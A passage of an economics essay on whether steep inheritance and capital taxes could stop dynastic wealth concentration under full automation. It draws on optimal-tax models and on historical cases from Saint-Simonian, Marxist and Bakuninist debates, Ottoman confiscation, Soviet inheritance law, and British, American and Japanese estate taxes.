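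Here b is what people without an inheritance leave to their own heirs, and y is what they earn, both relative to the national average. In France and the United States, b is about 0.65 and y about 0.9. The weight m (0.7) measures the extent to which people leave wealth for their heirs' sake, and k (1.82) is how much an inheritance grows relative to the economy in one generation. The elasticity of bequests, ε, is 0.2, which means that bequests shrink by about 0.2% when the share that heirs keep after tax falls by 1%. With these numbers, the best tax rate is 60%.

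The rate depends heavily on ε and m. Piketty and Saez got about 70% if bequests do not respond to the tax, and about 35% if ε is 1, a value they consider implausibly high. If nobody cared what their heirs received, the rate would be over 80%. They got rates above 80% for Paris between 1872 and 1937, when a tenth of heirs received over 90% of all inheritances. The bottom 70% of today's heirs would prefer nearly the same high rate, while those who inherit the most would do best with a subsidy.

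The two papers disagree largely because they assume different sources of inequality. In Farhi and Werning's basic model, the parents inherited nothing, so a tax on earnings can address the inequality between them. In Piketty and Saez's model, two people with the same wage may have inherited very different amounts, and a tax on earnings cannot address that difference. An automated economy would look much more like Piketty and Saez's model.

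Even so, Piketty and Saez's formula does not support the highest rates in the table. If inheritances grew much faster than the economy, k would be very large and the best rate would approach 1 ÷ (1 + ε), or 83% when ε is 0.2. Above that rate, the tax discourages so much saving that raising it further brings in less money. A 95% tax would exceed this limit unless ε were below about 0.05. A government might still choose 95% to prevent a few families from becoming too powerful, but neither paper counts that as a benefit.

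### Bequests nobody planned

How much a tax at death discourages saving depends on why people die with money. *To Leave or Not to Leave* (Kopczuk and Lupton, 2007) studied about 1,575 single, retired Americans aged roughly 70 and over. It treated unusually low spending, given a person's wealth, income and life expectancy, as a sign that they wanted to leave a bequest. About three quarters of the group seemed to have this motive, and it reduced their spending by about 25%. Having children made surprisingly little difference.

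Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that 78% of the group's wealth would go to heirs, and that the wish to leave a bequest explained 53% of this inherited wealth. The other 47%, more than a third of all the group's wealth, would pass to heirs only because the owners died before spending it. Taxing these unplanned bequests would discourage little saving, which is why Trammell and Patel prefer taxing large inheritances to taxing the capital or spending of the living.

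This evidence may not carry over to the largest fortunes. The average person in the sample had about $180,000, and billionaires are unlikely to leave estates merely because they died before spending the money. Families with a large growth gap are also, by definition, unusually determined savers. But the method cannot distinguish saving for heirs from saving to be rich for its own sake, and someone who saves for status has little reason to stop because the government will take the money later.

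Piketty and Saez cite American estimates of ε between 0.1 and 0.2. If those estimates held at every tax rate, a 45% tax would shrink bequests by 6–11% and a 95% tax would shrink them by 26–45%. The second range is a big extrapolation. If families saved less in response to the tax, their fortunes would outgrow the economy by less, which would partly reduce the need for the tax.

### When saving drives growth

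Lower saving does more damage in an automated economy. Today's richest economies grow mainly because technology improves, so if people save less, the economy ends up smaller but keeps growing at the same rate. Under full automation, capital can build more capital without additional workers, so the growth rate itself depends on how much people save.

Suppose a tax makes people cut their saving by a seventh. In a standard model of today's economy, with a capital share of one third, output eventually falls by about 7%. In an automated economy with a 50% return, the same cut might lower the saving rate from 70% to 60% and growth from 35% to 30% a year. After 30 years, the economy would be less than a quarter of the size it would have been without the tax.

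That loss is far larger than any in today's tax debates. But the slower economy would reach the same size only five years later, and many people might accept that delay to avoid a hereditary elite. Trammell and Patel think a progressive capital tax would be worth its cost to anyone who wants to limit inequality.

How much the tax slows growth depends partly on how the government uses the revenue. If rich families invest their money and everyone else spends what the government gives them, redistribution slows growth even if the tax doesn't discourage anyone from saving. The government could avoid this part of the slowdown by giving people capital that they can't quickly spend, or by investing the money itself.

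### Taxing spending instead

A flat consumption tax would avoid distorting the choice between spending now and saving. Without tax, someone who has $100 and can earn 50% in a year can buy $100 of goods now or $150 next year. A 25% tax on purchases reduces this to $80 now or $120 next year, so waiting still gets them 50% more. A 50% tax on capital income would leave them with $100 now or $125 next year, which cuts the reward for waiting from 50% to 25%.

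Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a one-time tax on existing wealth plus a tax on wages. Without wages, only the one-time tax remains, and owners can't avoid it by saving less. If the government raised the rate without limit and shared the revenue equally, everyone's consumption would become almost equal while saving stayed efficient. In practice, evasion and black markets would limit the rate. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that some tax on capital income would then be worthwhile, because a small one redistributes money and barely distorts saving.

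But a flat consumption tax does not stop wealth from concentrating. The wealth of a family that saves 90% of its income still grows faster than that of a family that saves 70%, and the first family pays less tax each year relative to its income. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel wrote that a flat tax with equal payments to everyone would slow the concentration of capital, but that it would still eventually become complete. To prevent that, the expected lifetime tax bill has to rise faster than wealth. A progressive consumption tax might achieve this, but if the rich expected lower rates in the future, they could wait to spend.

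The choice of tax depends on the goal. A consumption tax is probably the better way to give everyone a good standard of living. But if the goal is to prevent a few families from owning nearly everything and using it to control politics, the tax has to reduce what they own.

### Would workers pay for it?

Albrecht (2026) objected in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that taxes on capital would hurt workers as long as wages matter. Savers want a certain return for putting off their spending, perhaps 3–5% a year after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that, they save less, and capital becomes scarcer until the pre-tax return has risen enough to offset the tax. Owners then earn the same after-tax return as before, while workers have less equipment and earn lower wages. An international agreement would not solve this, because people can avoid the tax by not saving, wherever they live.

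Taxing capital income can lower wages substantially. Suppose savers require a 4% return after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, so the return before tax has to rise to 8%. In a standard model with a capital share of one third and no depreciation, wages eventually fall by 29%. Even if workers received all the revenue, it would replace only about 60% of their lost wages.

This result depends on savers as a group demanding a fixed return, but the growth gap exists because some people save much more than others. If the tax applies only to the largest fortunes, smaller savers may supply the missing capital at the old return, and wages need not fall much. Smaller savers would find it harder to fill the gap as the largest owners' share of capital grew. Albrecht's objection is also weaker against an inheritance tax, to the extent that people leave bequests by accident or save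 for status.

Albrecht's objection also doesn't apply to every kind of profit. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will invest, from rents, which are anything above that. A monopoly that expects $100 million more than it needs will go ahead even if it has to pay $60 million of the excess in tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) includes a similar result. In its model, a proportional tax on profits doesn't change how much work firms automate, because the choice that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it. This result applies to firms that can already pay for their investments, whereas Albrecht's objection is about whether savers will provide the money.

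Albrecht's argument is strongest for a long transition in which the capital share rises to perhaps 60 or 70% but workers still matter. He thinks the economy might never get past that stage. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, accumulation can continue without limit only if new capital keeps earning 33% a year before depreciation.

If the economy reaches full automation, the objection about wages mostly no longer applies, because production doesn't depend on workers. A tax on capital could then reduce the return without halting accumulation, since the return would stay above what savers require. With a 50% return after depreciation and savers who want 4%, a tax on capital income would have to exceed 92% before saving stopped being worthwhile. Albrecht maintains that taxing capital would still fail because owners would accumulate less. Tax rates below 92%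 would slow growth, but the government could use the revenue to support people who own nothing.

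## Attempts to abolish inheritance outright

Some reformers have wanted to go beyond the tax rates in the previous section and leave heirs nothing, which amounts to an inheritance tax of 100%. The Ottoman Empire took the estates of many of its officials for centuries, and Soviet Russia abolished inheritance for almost everyone in 1918, but both later gave up the policy. Great private fortunes still did not return to Russia until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, because the state had also taken over capital. Half a century before the revolution, socialists had argued about whether to abolish inheritance or take over capital first.

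### The state as everyone's heir

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French nobleman who wrote about the coming industrial society, died in 1825. His followers, the Saint-Simonians, went further than he had and called for an end to inheritance. In public lectures from 1828 to 1830, they divided society into workers and idlers. Idlers lived on rent and interest, which the Saint-Simonians thought came out of what workers produced. The French Revolution had abolished noble privileges and the eldest son's right to inherit more than his siblings, but not income from rent and interest. Because children inherited land and capital, the same families kept collecting this income.

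Lutz (2018), in *The Saint-Simonians and the birth of social justice in France*, explains that the Saint-Simonians did not object to individuals owning tools and machines. They regarded ownership as a job that should go to whoever could do it best. When a mill owner died, the state would inherit the mill and entrust it to the most capable person available, who could run it for life but could not leave it to a son.

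The plan's weakness is that someone has to judge ability, and the judges would be tempted to overrate their own children. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill admired the group's theory of history but recalled, in a passage Lutz quotes, that he was not ready to join them even in questioning hereditary property. Nobody tried the plan. The Saint-Simonians turned into a religious sect, a court sent their leader, Prosper Enfantin, to prison for a year, and the movement broke up in the early 1830s.

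### Bakunin and Marx at Basel

In September 1869, 75 delegates of the International Workingmen's Association, a federation of trade unions and socialist groups, met in Basel. They voted 54 to 4 that society had the right to abolish private ownership of land, and then turned to inheritance. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wanted the congress to call for the complete abolition of inheritance. Karl Marx, who did not attend but wrote the report of the association's General Council, thought this was the wrong place to start. Both men wanted to end private ownership of capital, and Marx had included the abolition of inheritance among the demands of *The Communist Manifesto* in 1848.

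Marx argued in *Report of the General Council* that inheritance is an effect of private capital, not its cause. A landlord can live off other people's work because he owns land, and inheritance only determines who gets this power when he dies. In the same way, people inherited slaves because slavery existed. If society owned the means of production, nobody would have any to leave, and the right to inherit them would disappear without a law against it.

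Marx had made a more practical case to the General Council in July. According to the *Record of Marx's Speech on The right of inheritance*, he said that a working class strong enough to abolish inheritance would also be strong enough to take the capital directly, which would be simpler. If Britain ended the inheritance of land, 15,000 lords and 15,000 ladies would have to die before the land became available, whereas a workers' parliament could start collecting money at once by ordering tenants to pay their rent to the treasury. He also said that owners could get around a ban on wills by giving their property away before they died, and that abolition would frighten people and provoke strong opposition because they save mainly to protect their children from want.

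The imaginary country from the first section shows how long the delay might be. About 1.5% of its wealth passes on at death each year. If the state took all of this, and its holdings then grew as fast as everyone else's, it would own 36% of the country's wealth after 30 years and half after 46. Longer lives would extend the delay, and if medicine ended aging, as Mowshowitz expects, the delay might never end.

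In the meantime, Marx wanted higher and more progressive inheritance taxes, with small sums such as £50 exempt. He also favored limits on what people could leave by will. But he would have kept the family's automatic right to inherit until society could provide for children in some other way.

Bakunin, in *On the Question of the Right of Inheritance*, accepted that inheritance law began as an effect of private property, but argued that it had since become a cause that helped sustain both private property and the state. His main example was the peasantry. If a revolutionary government tried to seize the land of millions of small farmers, he argued, they would turn against it and it would have to use force. He proposed to leave them on their plots but abolish their right to pass the land on. He expected that, without legal protection, their holdings would become collective property under the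 pressure of events.

Some workers worried about what would happen to their own children. Bakunin answered them in the *Report of the Committee on the Question of Inheritance*, which he wrote for the association's Geneva branches. He argued that a worker's children might lose a few hundred francs of savings, but society would give them a better upbringing than 40,000 francs could buy. He also denied that people would stop working if they had nothing to leave. Work is a human need, he wrote, and people hate it only because it is excessive, forced and badly suited to them. He would let families keep objects of sentimental value. He thought reforms might abolish inheritance within 20 or 30 years if property owners cooperated, which he considered unlikely, and that otherwise a revolution would abolish it on the first day.

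Bakunin's side got more votes than the General Council. The committee's resolution, reproduced in the memoir *Sixty Years in the Social-Democratic Movement*, condemned even small inheritances as an unjust privilege. According to Stekloff's *History of The First International*, 32 delegates voted for it, 23 voted against and 13 abstained. The congress did not formally adopt it because it lacked a majority of those present. The General Council's text received 19 votes for and 37 against.

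Bakunin had a good point about heirs. Without inheritance, a family's growth gap would last only one lifetime, because the next generation would start from nothing. But Marx's point about living owners becomes stronger as returns rise. In the previous section's example, a family that saves 90% of its income at a 50% return multiplies its share of wealth 20-fold in 30 years. Under full automation, a single owner could become extremely powerful without inheriting or bequeathing anything.

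### The estates of Ottoman officials

Thirty years before the Basel congress, the Ottoman Empire gave up a practice that came close to abolishing inheritance for its ruling class, which Turkish historians call *müsadere*. Arslantaş (2026), in *Confiscation as Governance in the Ottoman Empire, 1750-1839*, defines it as the confiscation of the estates of dismissed or deceased officials. In principle the sultan could also take other people's property, but the men who ran his administration and army were the most exposed.

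*The Practice of Confistication About Ruling Class in Ottoman State* describes how the state seized officials' property even when they had done nothing wrong and died of natural causes. It gives two motives: to stop anyone from becoming a rival to the central government, and to discourage officials from using their posts to get rich. The concern about rivals resembles the modern worry that great fortunes buy political power.

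Officials had ways to protect their families. Many people placed property in a *waqf*, an Islamic endowment that had to fund a particular service, such as a mosque or a school, forever. The founder could also arrange for relatives to run the endowment and draw an income from it. The most common motive was to shelter wealth for founders and their families, though piety and charity also played a part. Endowments and trusts have served the same purpose in many other tax systems.

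Powerful families could also bargain. In one case, a vizier argued for leniency because the family regularly supplied soldiers and knew its region too well for an outsider to replace it. The state therefore often took only part of an estate it had tried to confiscate. A rule that exempts the people the government most depends on is poorly suited to breaking up the most powerful families.

Confiscations rose to unprecedented levels after 1750, when the Ottoman Empire was short of money and fighting costly wars. They could also be openly political. *Ottoman Empire in Years 1826-1839 Confiscation* describes how Sultan Mahmud II abolished the Janissaries, the old infantry corps, in 1826 and then seized their property, along with that of most lodges of the Bektashi, a religious order close to the Janissaries.

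In 1838, a new Ottoman penal code for officials prohibited confiscation without a judge's ruling, and the Gülhane Edict of 1839 ended it for everyone. The edict was part of a campaign to catch up with western Europe. It made the elite's property secure but also took away some of their privileges, by ending officials' exemption from tax and promising legal equality to commoners and non-Muslims.

### Soviet Russia abolishes inheritance

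Within six months of taking power, the Bolsheviks went much further than the sultans. Their decree of 27 April 1918, translated on the archive page *Abolition of Inheritance* (1918), ended inheritance both by law and by will. When an owner died, the property went to the state, and the local soviet (council) took charge of it. The decree also covered people who had died earlier, if their heirs had not yet taken possession.

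But it made a large exception for relatives in need. Until the government set up general social support, the dead person's spouse, descendants, parents, grandparents and siblings could draw an allowance from the estate if they could not work and had too little to live on. Children born outside marriage had the same rights as other children. Social security officials decided the amounts, and if there was not enough for everyone, the neediest came first. The allowances took priority over the dead person's debts. Relatives who did not come forward within a year lost their claim.

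Small estates were exempt. If the property was worth no more than 10,000 rubles, or consisted of a farmhouse, furniture and the tools of a working household, it passed directly into the control of the spouse and close relatives. The justice ministry soon clarified that the 10,000-ruble limit did not apply to farms the deceased had worked alone or with only a wife and young children, according to Moszyńska (2017) in *Rewolucja październikowa a polskie prawo spadkowe*, a Polish study of the revolution's influence on inheritance law.

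These exceptions covered most of the population. Alexander Goikhbarg, a leading Soviet jurist of the time, estimated that 99% of peasants had less than 10,000 rubles to leave (Kawamoto 2019, *Socialism and the Right of Inheritance*). The government had already banned private ownership of land and begun to nationalize banks and industry, so the rich had less to leave too. The Bolsheviks made the exceptions because they had no welfare system to replace what families provided, as Marx had warned. Jurists at first described the small-estate rule as poor relief, and only later as inheritance.

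### Why inheritance came back

The government restored inheritance four years later because it wanted investment. After years of war and economic collapse, it had launched the New Economic Policy, which allowed private trade and small-scale private production, and it hoped to attract foreign capital as well. Kawamoto reports that the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had asked for a recognized system of law as a condition of economic ties. Pyotr Stuchka, the chairman of the Russian supreme court, later explained that big foreign investors wanted to provide for their families and would "not dare to come to us" unless the law let them.

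The Civil Code of November 1922, reproduced in *Rights of Inheritance* (1922), still limited inheritance to an estate of up to 10,000 gold rubles after debts. The only eligible heirs were the spouse, children, grandchildren, great-grandchildren, and people who could not support themselves and had depended on the deceased for at least a year. They took equal shares unless a will divided the property differently among them, and a will could not name anyone else. Ordinary household goods went to those who had lived with the deceased and did not count towards the limit.

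A limit of 10,000 rubles probably did little to reassure investors with millions at stake. The government removed it in 1926 and relied on a progressive inheritance tax instead. According to Moszyńska, the top rate was 50% at first and later rose to 90%. This was the closest the Soviet Union came to the steep taxes of the previous section, but the country soon had few large fortunes left to tax. At the end of the 1920s, the government abandoned the New Economic Policy, took over most of the remaining private businesses and forced peasants into collective farms. Many peasants died as a result. Bakunin had warned that seizing small farms would require force against the peasants.

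The Soviet government retreated again in 1936, confident that private capital was gone for good. A new constitution guaranteed the right to inherit personal property, which meant wages, savings and things for everyday use. Private property, which in Soviet usage meant owning the means of production and living off other people's work, remained illegal. Stalin said the guarantee needed no special explanation when he addressed the congress that adopted the constitution.

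Incentives were another reason. The government had begun to reward productive workers with higher pay, and it celebrated the coal miner Alexei Stakhanov for his comfortable home as well as his output. People who worked partly for their families might work harder if they could leave them their savings. One jurist Kawamoto quotes listed higher productivity among the aims of inheritance law. Bakunin had expected people to work just as well without this incentive, but the Soviet leadership evidently did not want to rely on that.

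Jurists also came to think that the circle of heirs was unfair. Parents had a legal duty to support their children but could not inherit from them unless they had been their dependents. The Second World War made the problem urgent, because so many sons and daughters died before their parents. Cowley (2009), in *Negotiating Soviet Inheritance Law, 1917-1965*, found that letters and petitions from citizens helped to bring about a reform in 1945. It created three groups of heirs, each of which inherited only if nobody in the group before it could:

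- children and other descendants, the spouse, parents who could not work, and dependents;
- parents who could work;
- brothers and sisters.

The Soviet government dropped its inheritance tax in 1943. A further reform in 1961 let people leave their property to almost anyone, as long as they set aside a share for young children and dependents. By then, Soviet inheritance law looked much like that of a Western country.

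### Why private capital did not come back with it

Inheritance law had changed enormously since 1918, but the property people could own had changed even more. A Soviet citizen could inherit savings, a car or a country house, but not a factory, a bank or a block of shares, because nobody could own those. Cowley concludes that Soviet officials largely succeeded in abolishing private capital, and that the country had no heirs to great unearned incomes. A new class of very rich owners, such as Boris Berezovsky and Roman Abramovich, emerged only when the system collapsed in 1991.

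People did use some of their personal property as capital on a small scale, by renting out rooms and using their cars as taxis. The authorities disapproved but could not stop them. People also fought over inheritances as bitterly as anyone in the West. Housing was so scarce that relatives sometimes spent years in court over part of a house, and Cowley found that widening the circle of heirs led to more disputes among in-laws and siblings. Winning these disputes did not give the heirs control over anyone else's livelihood.

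The Soviet experience largely supports Marx's side of the argument. The government kept compromising on abolition while private capital remained, and could safely allow inheritance once that capital was gone. But this is one case, and a dictatorship that killed or imprisoned its opponents could prevent the return of private capital in ways a democracy could not. Public ownership also concentrated economic power in the officials who ran the state, and would do so again if governments owned the capital in an automated economy.

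### What families keep after losing their property

Expropriation takes a family's property, but parents still pass on skills, attitudes and useful friends. Two groups of economists have studied whether these are enough to restore the family's position.

*Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and four co-authors, examines China, where the Communists took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950 and the Cultural Revolution later disrupted elite education. It uses historical records and modern census and survey data to compare the grandchildren of the old elite with other people. The revolutions made the population much more equal for a time, but the elite's grandchildren now earn 16% more than other people and have over 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and his co-authors attribute this to knowledge, skills and values passed down within families, and to networks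 of relatives that survived the revolutions.

The Chinese evidence shows that the old elite's descendants became more successful than average, but not that they recovered their families' fortunes. Their 16% income advantage is much smaller than the advantage of owning a village's best land. They also gained it after China had reopened its markets, which let educated people earn more and start businesses again.

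Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found a faster recovery in the American South. Emancipation freed nearly four million people and wiped out the wealth that slaveholders had held in them. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021) used census records to compare white families who were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. By 1870, the families with more slaves had lost much more. Yet their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the other families by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

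The comparison covers only families who were well off before the war, so it does not show that the planter class as a whole regained what it had lost. Most former slaveholders also kept their land. Ager and colleagues find evidence that marriage and connections with other elite families probably helped families recover, while skills and entrepreneurship seem to have mattered less. That differs from the Chinese case, perhaps because the South still had many rich families to marry into.

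### If skills no longer pay

Recovery through skills would be much harder in an automated economy. Suppose the government has divided all capital equally, and the descendants of the old elite earn 16% higher wages than everyone else. With a labor share of 70%, their total income is about 11% above average. With a labor share of 10%, it is only 1.6% above average, and under full automation the advantage would be close to zero. No one without capital, including expropriated families, could then build wealth by working.

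Values, especially a habit of saving, might matter more than before. Even after an equal division of capital, the thriftiest families would pull ahead, though they would not necessarily be the old elite. A single redistribution would therefore change which families were rich without preventing a new hereditary class. To prevent one, the government would have to keep taxing large fortunes, or keep capital out of private hands as the Soviet Union did.

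The value of connections is harder to predict. As long as some families were still rich, marrying into one would be one of the few remaining ways to acquire a fortune. If the state owned the capital, the most useful relative would be an official who helped decide who could use it. The Saint-Simonians wanted to give capital to the ablest people. But when machines do the work, it is unclear what ability would mean, and well-connected families would have a strong incentive to define it in their own favor.

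## Steep death taxes and their effect on large fortunes

Soviet Russia got rid of great private fortunes by taking over capital. Britain, the United States and Japan left most capital in private hands and taxed large fortunes instead, at top rates that eventually reached 85%, 77% and 90%. They raised these rates mainly during wars and in the years after. Large fortunes shrank in this period, but it is hard to say how much the taxes contributed.

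### Britain: from 8% to 85%

Britain's *Finance Act, 1894* introduced an estate duty on everything that passed at a death, including land and "settled" property, which families had tied up for later generations. Rates started at 1% on estates above £100. The top rate was 8% on estates above £1 million (£116 million in 2025 prices), according to *A Taxing Inheritance* (2026), a report from the IEA, a free-market think tank.

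Each rate applied to the whole estate, so the headline and effective rates were the same, apart from reliefs and avoidance. Under the *Finance Act, 1894*, an estate of £150,000 owed 6%, or £9,000, while one of £151,000 owed 6.5%, or £9,815. The extra £1,000 increased the tax by £815.

The top rate of Britain's estate duty reached 40% in 1919, 80% in 1949 and 85% in 1969, when Parliament switched to marginal rates. Capital transfer tax, which also covered lifetime gifts, replaced the duty in the mid-1970s.

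Estate duty also became heavier on much smaller estates, which had little to do with dynastic wealth. A table in Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament, shows that in 1945–46 an estate had to be worth £221,900 in 1974 money to owe 25% of its value. By 1970–71, the figure had fallen to £57,500, also in 1974 money.

### The United States at 77%

Before 1916, Congress taxed inheritances during three conflicts and repealed the tax each time the need for money passed, but the estate tax it enacted that year lasted. According to *The Estate Tax*, a history by Jacobson, Raub and Johnson written for the American tax authority, the top rate was initially 10%, on the part of an estate above $5 million. It rose to 40% in 1924 and fell to 20% in 1926, when Congress also repealed the new gift tax. It then climbed during the Depression to 70% in 1935, but only on amounts above $50 million.

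From 1941 to 1976, the top US federal estate tax rate was 77%, on amounts above $10 million. The exemption stayed at $60,000 from 1942 onwards, so inflation made more and more families subject to the tax. About 7% of estates paid it in a typical year before 1976, according to the Tax Foundation's *History and Overview of Estate Taxes in the United States*.

The largest estates could often pay much less than 77%. From 1948, people could leave up to half of their estate to their spouse tax-free. A rich man who did so would owe at most 38.5% of his fortune at his death, and the half he left to his wife was not taxable until she died. Gifts were also taxed at lower rates than estates, so giving money away before death saved tax. Congress merged the gift and estate taxes in 1976, then cut the top rate in steps, to 55% by 1984 and 45% by 2007.

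### Japan's two 90% taxes

Before the Second World War, Japan did little to limit inherited wealth. The top rate of its first estate tax, introduced in 1905, was 1.8%, and the law let the eldest son inherit everything on favorable terms (Moriguchi and Saez, 2010, *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005*). After Japan's defeat, the American-led occupation wanted to break up the *zaibatsu*, family-controlled conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, and pushed through two of the steepest taxes on wealth that any capitalist country has tried.

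The first was a one-time tax on the living. *The Capital Levy Law* (1946) taxed what people owned at midnight on March 3, 1946. To block two obvious ways of avoiding the tax, it counted most gifts made since the previous November as still belonging to the giver and added together the wealth of relatives in the same household. Rates rose from 25% on wealth above ¥100,000 to 90% on wealth above ¥15 million.

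The schedule's effective rate on a fortune of ¥1 million is 54%. One member of the Mitsui family declared ¥47 million and owed 87% of it. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Allied Occupation of Japan, 1945-52*, the levy ended the Mitsui, Iwasaki, Sumitomo and Yasuda families' financial control over their conglomerates.

The second tax was meant to stop new dynasties from forming. In 1949, Carl Shoup, an economist at Columbia University, led a mission to redesign Japan's tax system. He recommended a lifetime accessions tax, which taxes the total gifts and inheritances a person receives over their life. Japan adopted it "almost to the letter", according to the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal and Monetary Policies as the Economy Stabilized*. The *Accessions Tax Law* (1950) set rates that rose from 25% to 90%, with the top rate applying to everything above ¥50 million (about $139,000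 at the time).

Because the rates rose with the lifetime total, heirs paid more on a later inheritance than on an earlier one of the same size. Ignoring exemptions, a daughter who received ¥5 million from her father and later ¥5 million from her mother would have owed ¥2.39 million (48%) on the first sum and ¥3.40 million (68%) on the second. On a lifetime total of ¥100 million, the effective rate was 84%.

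Shoup thought that a high inheritance tax would discourage work and business less than an equally high income tax would. He therefore wanted the top inheritance tax rate to be higher than the top income tax rate, which he recommended cutting from 85% to 55%. He also proposed an annual wealth tax of 0.5% to 3%, partly because he doubted that the inheritance tax alone would prevent wealth from becoming too concentrated. The wealth tax raised only ¥516 million in its first year.

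### Why Japan dropped the accessions tax

Neither new tax lasted long after the occupation ended. The government had probably accepted the accessions tax because it cared more about cutting income tax and expected to change the rules later. Opposition parties mostly objected that the exemption was so low that farmers and shopkeepers would have to pay. A representative of Mitsubishi's banking business told parliament that the rates were too high and that adding up a lifetime of gifts was impractical.

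As the occupation ended in 1952, Japan cut the top rate to 70% and doubled the exemption to ¥300,000. In 1953 it replaced the lifetime accessions tax with separate taxes on gifts and inheritances, and abolished the wealth tax. The official reason for ending the accessions tax was the paperwork. Heirs had to account for gifts received decades earlier, and tax offices had to keep files on people for life. Computers would make this record-keeping much easier now, so Japan's experience is weak evidence against an accessions tax today.

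Japan still taxed each heir separately, so a family could lower its bill by telling the tax office that five heirs had shared a farm when one son had taken over all of it. From 1958, the government therefore calculated the total tax as if the heirs had divided the estate in the proportions set by law, however they actually divided it.

### Were the rates high enough?

The growth-gap formula can also show how much faster than total wealth a fortune could grow before a given tax failed to offset the difference. The table assumes 30 years between deaths and a single heir. The last column assumes, as before, that the family saves 90% of its income and the average owner saves 70%.

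| Tax | Top rate | Growth gap it would cancel, per year | Highest return at which it would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1894 | 8% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| United States, 1926–31 | 20% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| United States, 1941–76 | 77% | 4.9% | 24% |
| Britain, 1949–69 | 80% | 5.4% | 27% |
| Japan, 1950–52 | 90% | 7.7% | 38% |

Returns on capital in the twentieth century were mostly between 5% and 10%, which would require a tax of 26% to 45%. The early taxes were too low, and the later ones were much higher than necessary, provided families actually paid them. None would have been enough at the 50% return that full automation might bring.

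Income taxes also made it easier for inheritance taxes to limit large fortunes. If a family earns 10% and pays 70% of it in income tax, its return is only 3%. The growth gap falls from 2% a year to 0.6%, and an inheritance tax of about 16% would cancel it. In Japan, the top income tax rate was between 60% and 75% from 1950 until 1988, according to Moriguchi and Saez. They point out that the great prewar fortunes grew when owners could reinvest almost all their income.

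Inflation may also shrink a high tax bill before it is paid. In 1945, France imposed a one-time levy on wealth, assessed at about 12% of a year's national income. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026) found that taxpayers paid only about 3.2%, because they could spread payments over several years while prices rose by around 50% a year. Even so, it judges the levy fairly successful. Japan's inflation was much worse, but its capital levy allowed payment in kind, and inflation does not erode the value of a payment made in shares or land.

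### What destroyed the Japanese fortunes

Large estates shrank more in Japan than anywhere else. Moriguchi and Saez used tax records to track the largest estates, counting one for every 10,000 adult deaths. Their average size, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of 140 between 1936 and 1949. The capital levy took more than 70% of the property of the 5,000 richest households. A 70% tax leaves about a third of a fortune and an 87% tax leaves about an eighth, so something else must have shrunk these estates by a further factor of roughly 20 to 40.

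Many events could explain why Japan's large fortunes shrank. The wartime government capped dividends and controlled rents. Bombing and other war damage destroyed a quarter of the country's physical assets. Consumer prices rose by 5,300% between 1944 and 1948, which wiped out the value of bonds and bank deposits. The occupation authorities made landlords sell their farmland for a small fraction of its value, and took shares from the zaibatsu families to resell to employees and other investors. Shares fell from 26% of the value of large estates in 1935 to 5% in 1950.

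The richest 1%'s share of all income fell from 20% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945, before any of the postwar taxes were introduced. Moriguchi and Saez therefore attribute most of the fall in income inequality to the war, and argue that the occupation's reforms mattered because they kept inequality from returning.

The later estate records are consistent with this. In the 1930s the largest 0.01% of estates were about 100 times as big as those in the lower half of the top 1%. By 1949 they were about 20 times as big, and the ratio was about the same in 2005. After adjusting for inflation, the very largest estates were also smaller in 2005 than in 1936, even though GDP per head had grown tenfold. The early figures are imprecise and official values understate the price of land, but these problems are unlikely to account for all of such a large change.

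Japan kept a top inheritance tax rate of around 70% for most of this period, which may be why the largest fortunes did not pull away from the rest again. Other policies could have had the same effect. The government gave tax breaks to small savers, and laws that protected tenants made it less profitable to be a landlord. Banks and other companies came to own most large firms, which paid low dividends. These policies overlapped with the steep inheritance tax for decades, so its effect can't be isolated. The records also list the size of estates without following families, so they show that the largest fortunes were less far ahead, but not whether their owners were grandchildren of the prewar rich or newcomers.

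### Why top shares fell in Britain and America

*Top Wealth Shares in the UK over More Than a Century* (Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli, 2018) estimates that the richest 1% in Britain owned about 70% of all wealth before the First World War and around 20% by 1980. In the United States, the share of the richest 1% fell from nearly 40% around 1930 to about 21% in 2000, according to *Top Wealth Shares in the United States, 1916–2000* (Kopczuk and Saez, 2004). Both series rely on estate tax records, so they may miss wealth that families hid from the tax authorities. Estimates based on income tax records, by contrast, show American wealth becoming much more concentrated again after about 1980.

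Piketty argues that wars, inflation and the Depression destroyed large fortunes, and that steep taxes on income and inheritance then stopped the rich from rebuilding them. The Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström disagrees. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), he argues that wealth became more equal mainly because ordinary people bought homes and saved for pensions.

The richest people's share of wealth can fall substantially even if they lose nothing. Suppose the richest 1% own $60 billion and everyone else owns $40 billion. If everyone else's wealth grows to $140 billion while the richest 1% still own $60 billion, the top share drops from 60% to 30%.

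By a rough calculation, estate taxes could have caused only part of the fall. In the imaginary country from the first section, 1.5% of wealth passes on at death each year. If the same were true of the richest 1%, and the government took 80% of what they left, the tax would remove about 1.2% of their wealth a year. The richest 1%'s share of Britain's wealth shrank by about 1.9% a year between 1914 and 1980. But the top rate was 40% or less until 1930, and most estates in the top 1% were too small to pay it, so the duty probably caused well under half of the decline.

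Timing also makes it less likely that estate taxes caused the sudden drops. A tax at death applies to a fortune only once in a generation. About 14% of the group's wealth would pass at death over ten years, so even a 77% tax on all of it would shrink the group's holdings by only about 11%. In the United States, much of the fall came between 1929 and the end of the 1940s, and the tax was at its highest rate only in the last part of that period. The top share then stayed fairly low for decades. The 77% rate may have prevented a recovery, but the share might have stayed low without it.

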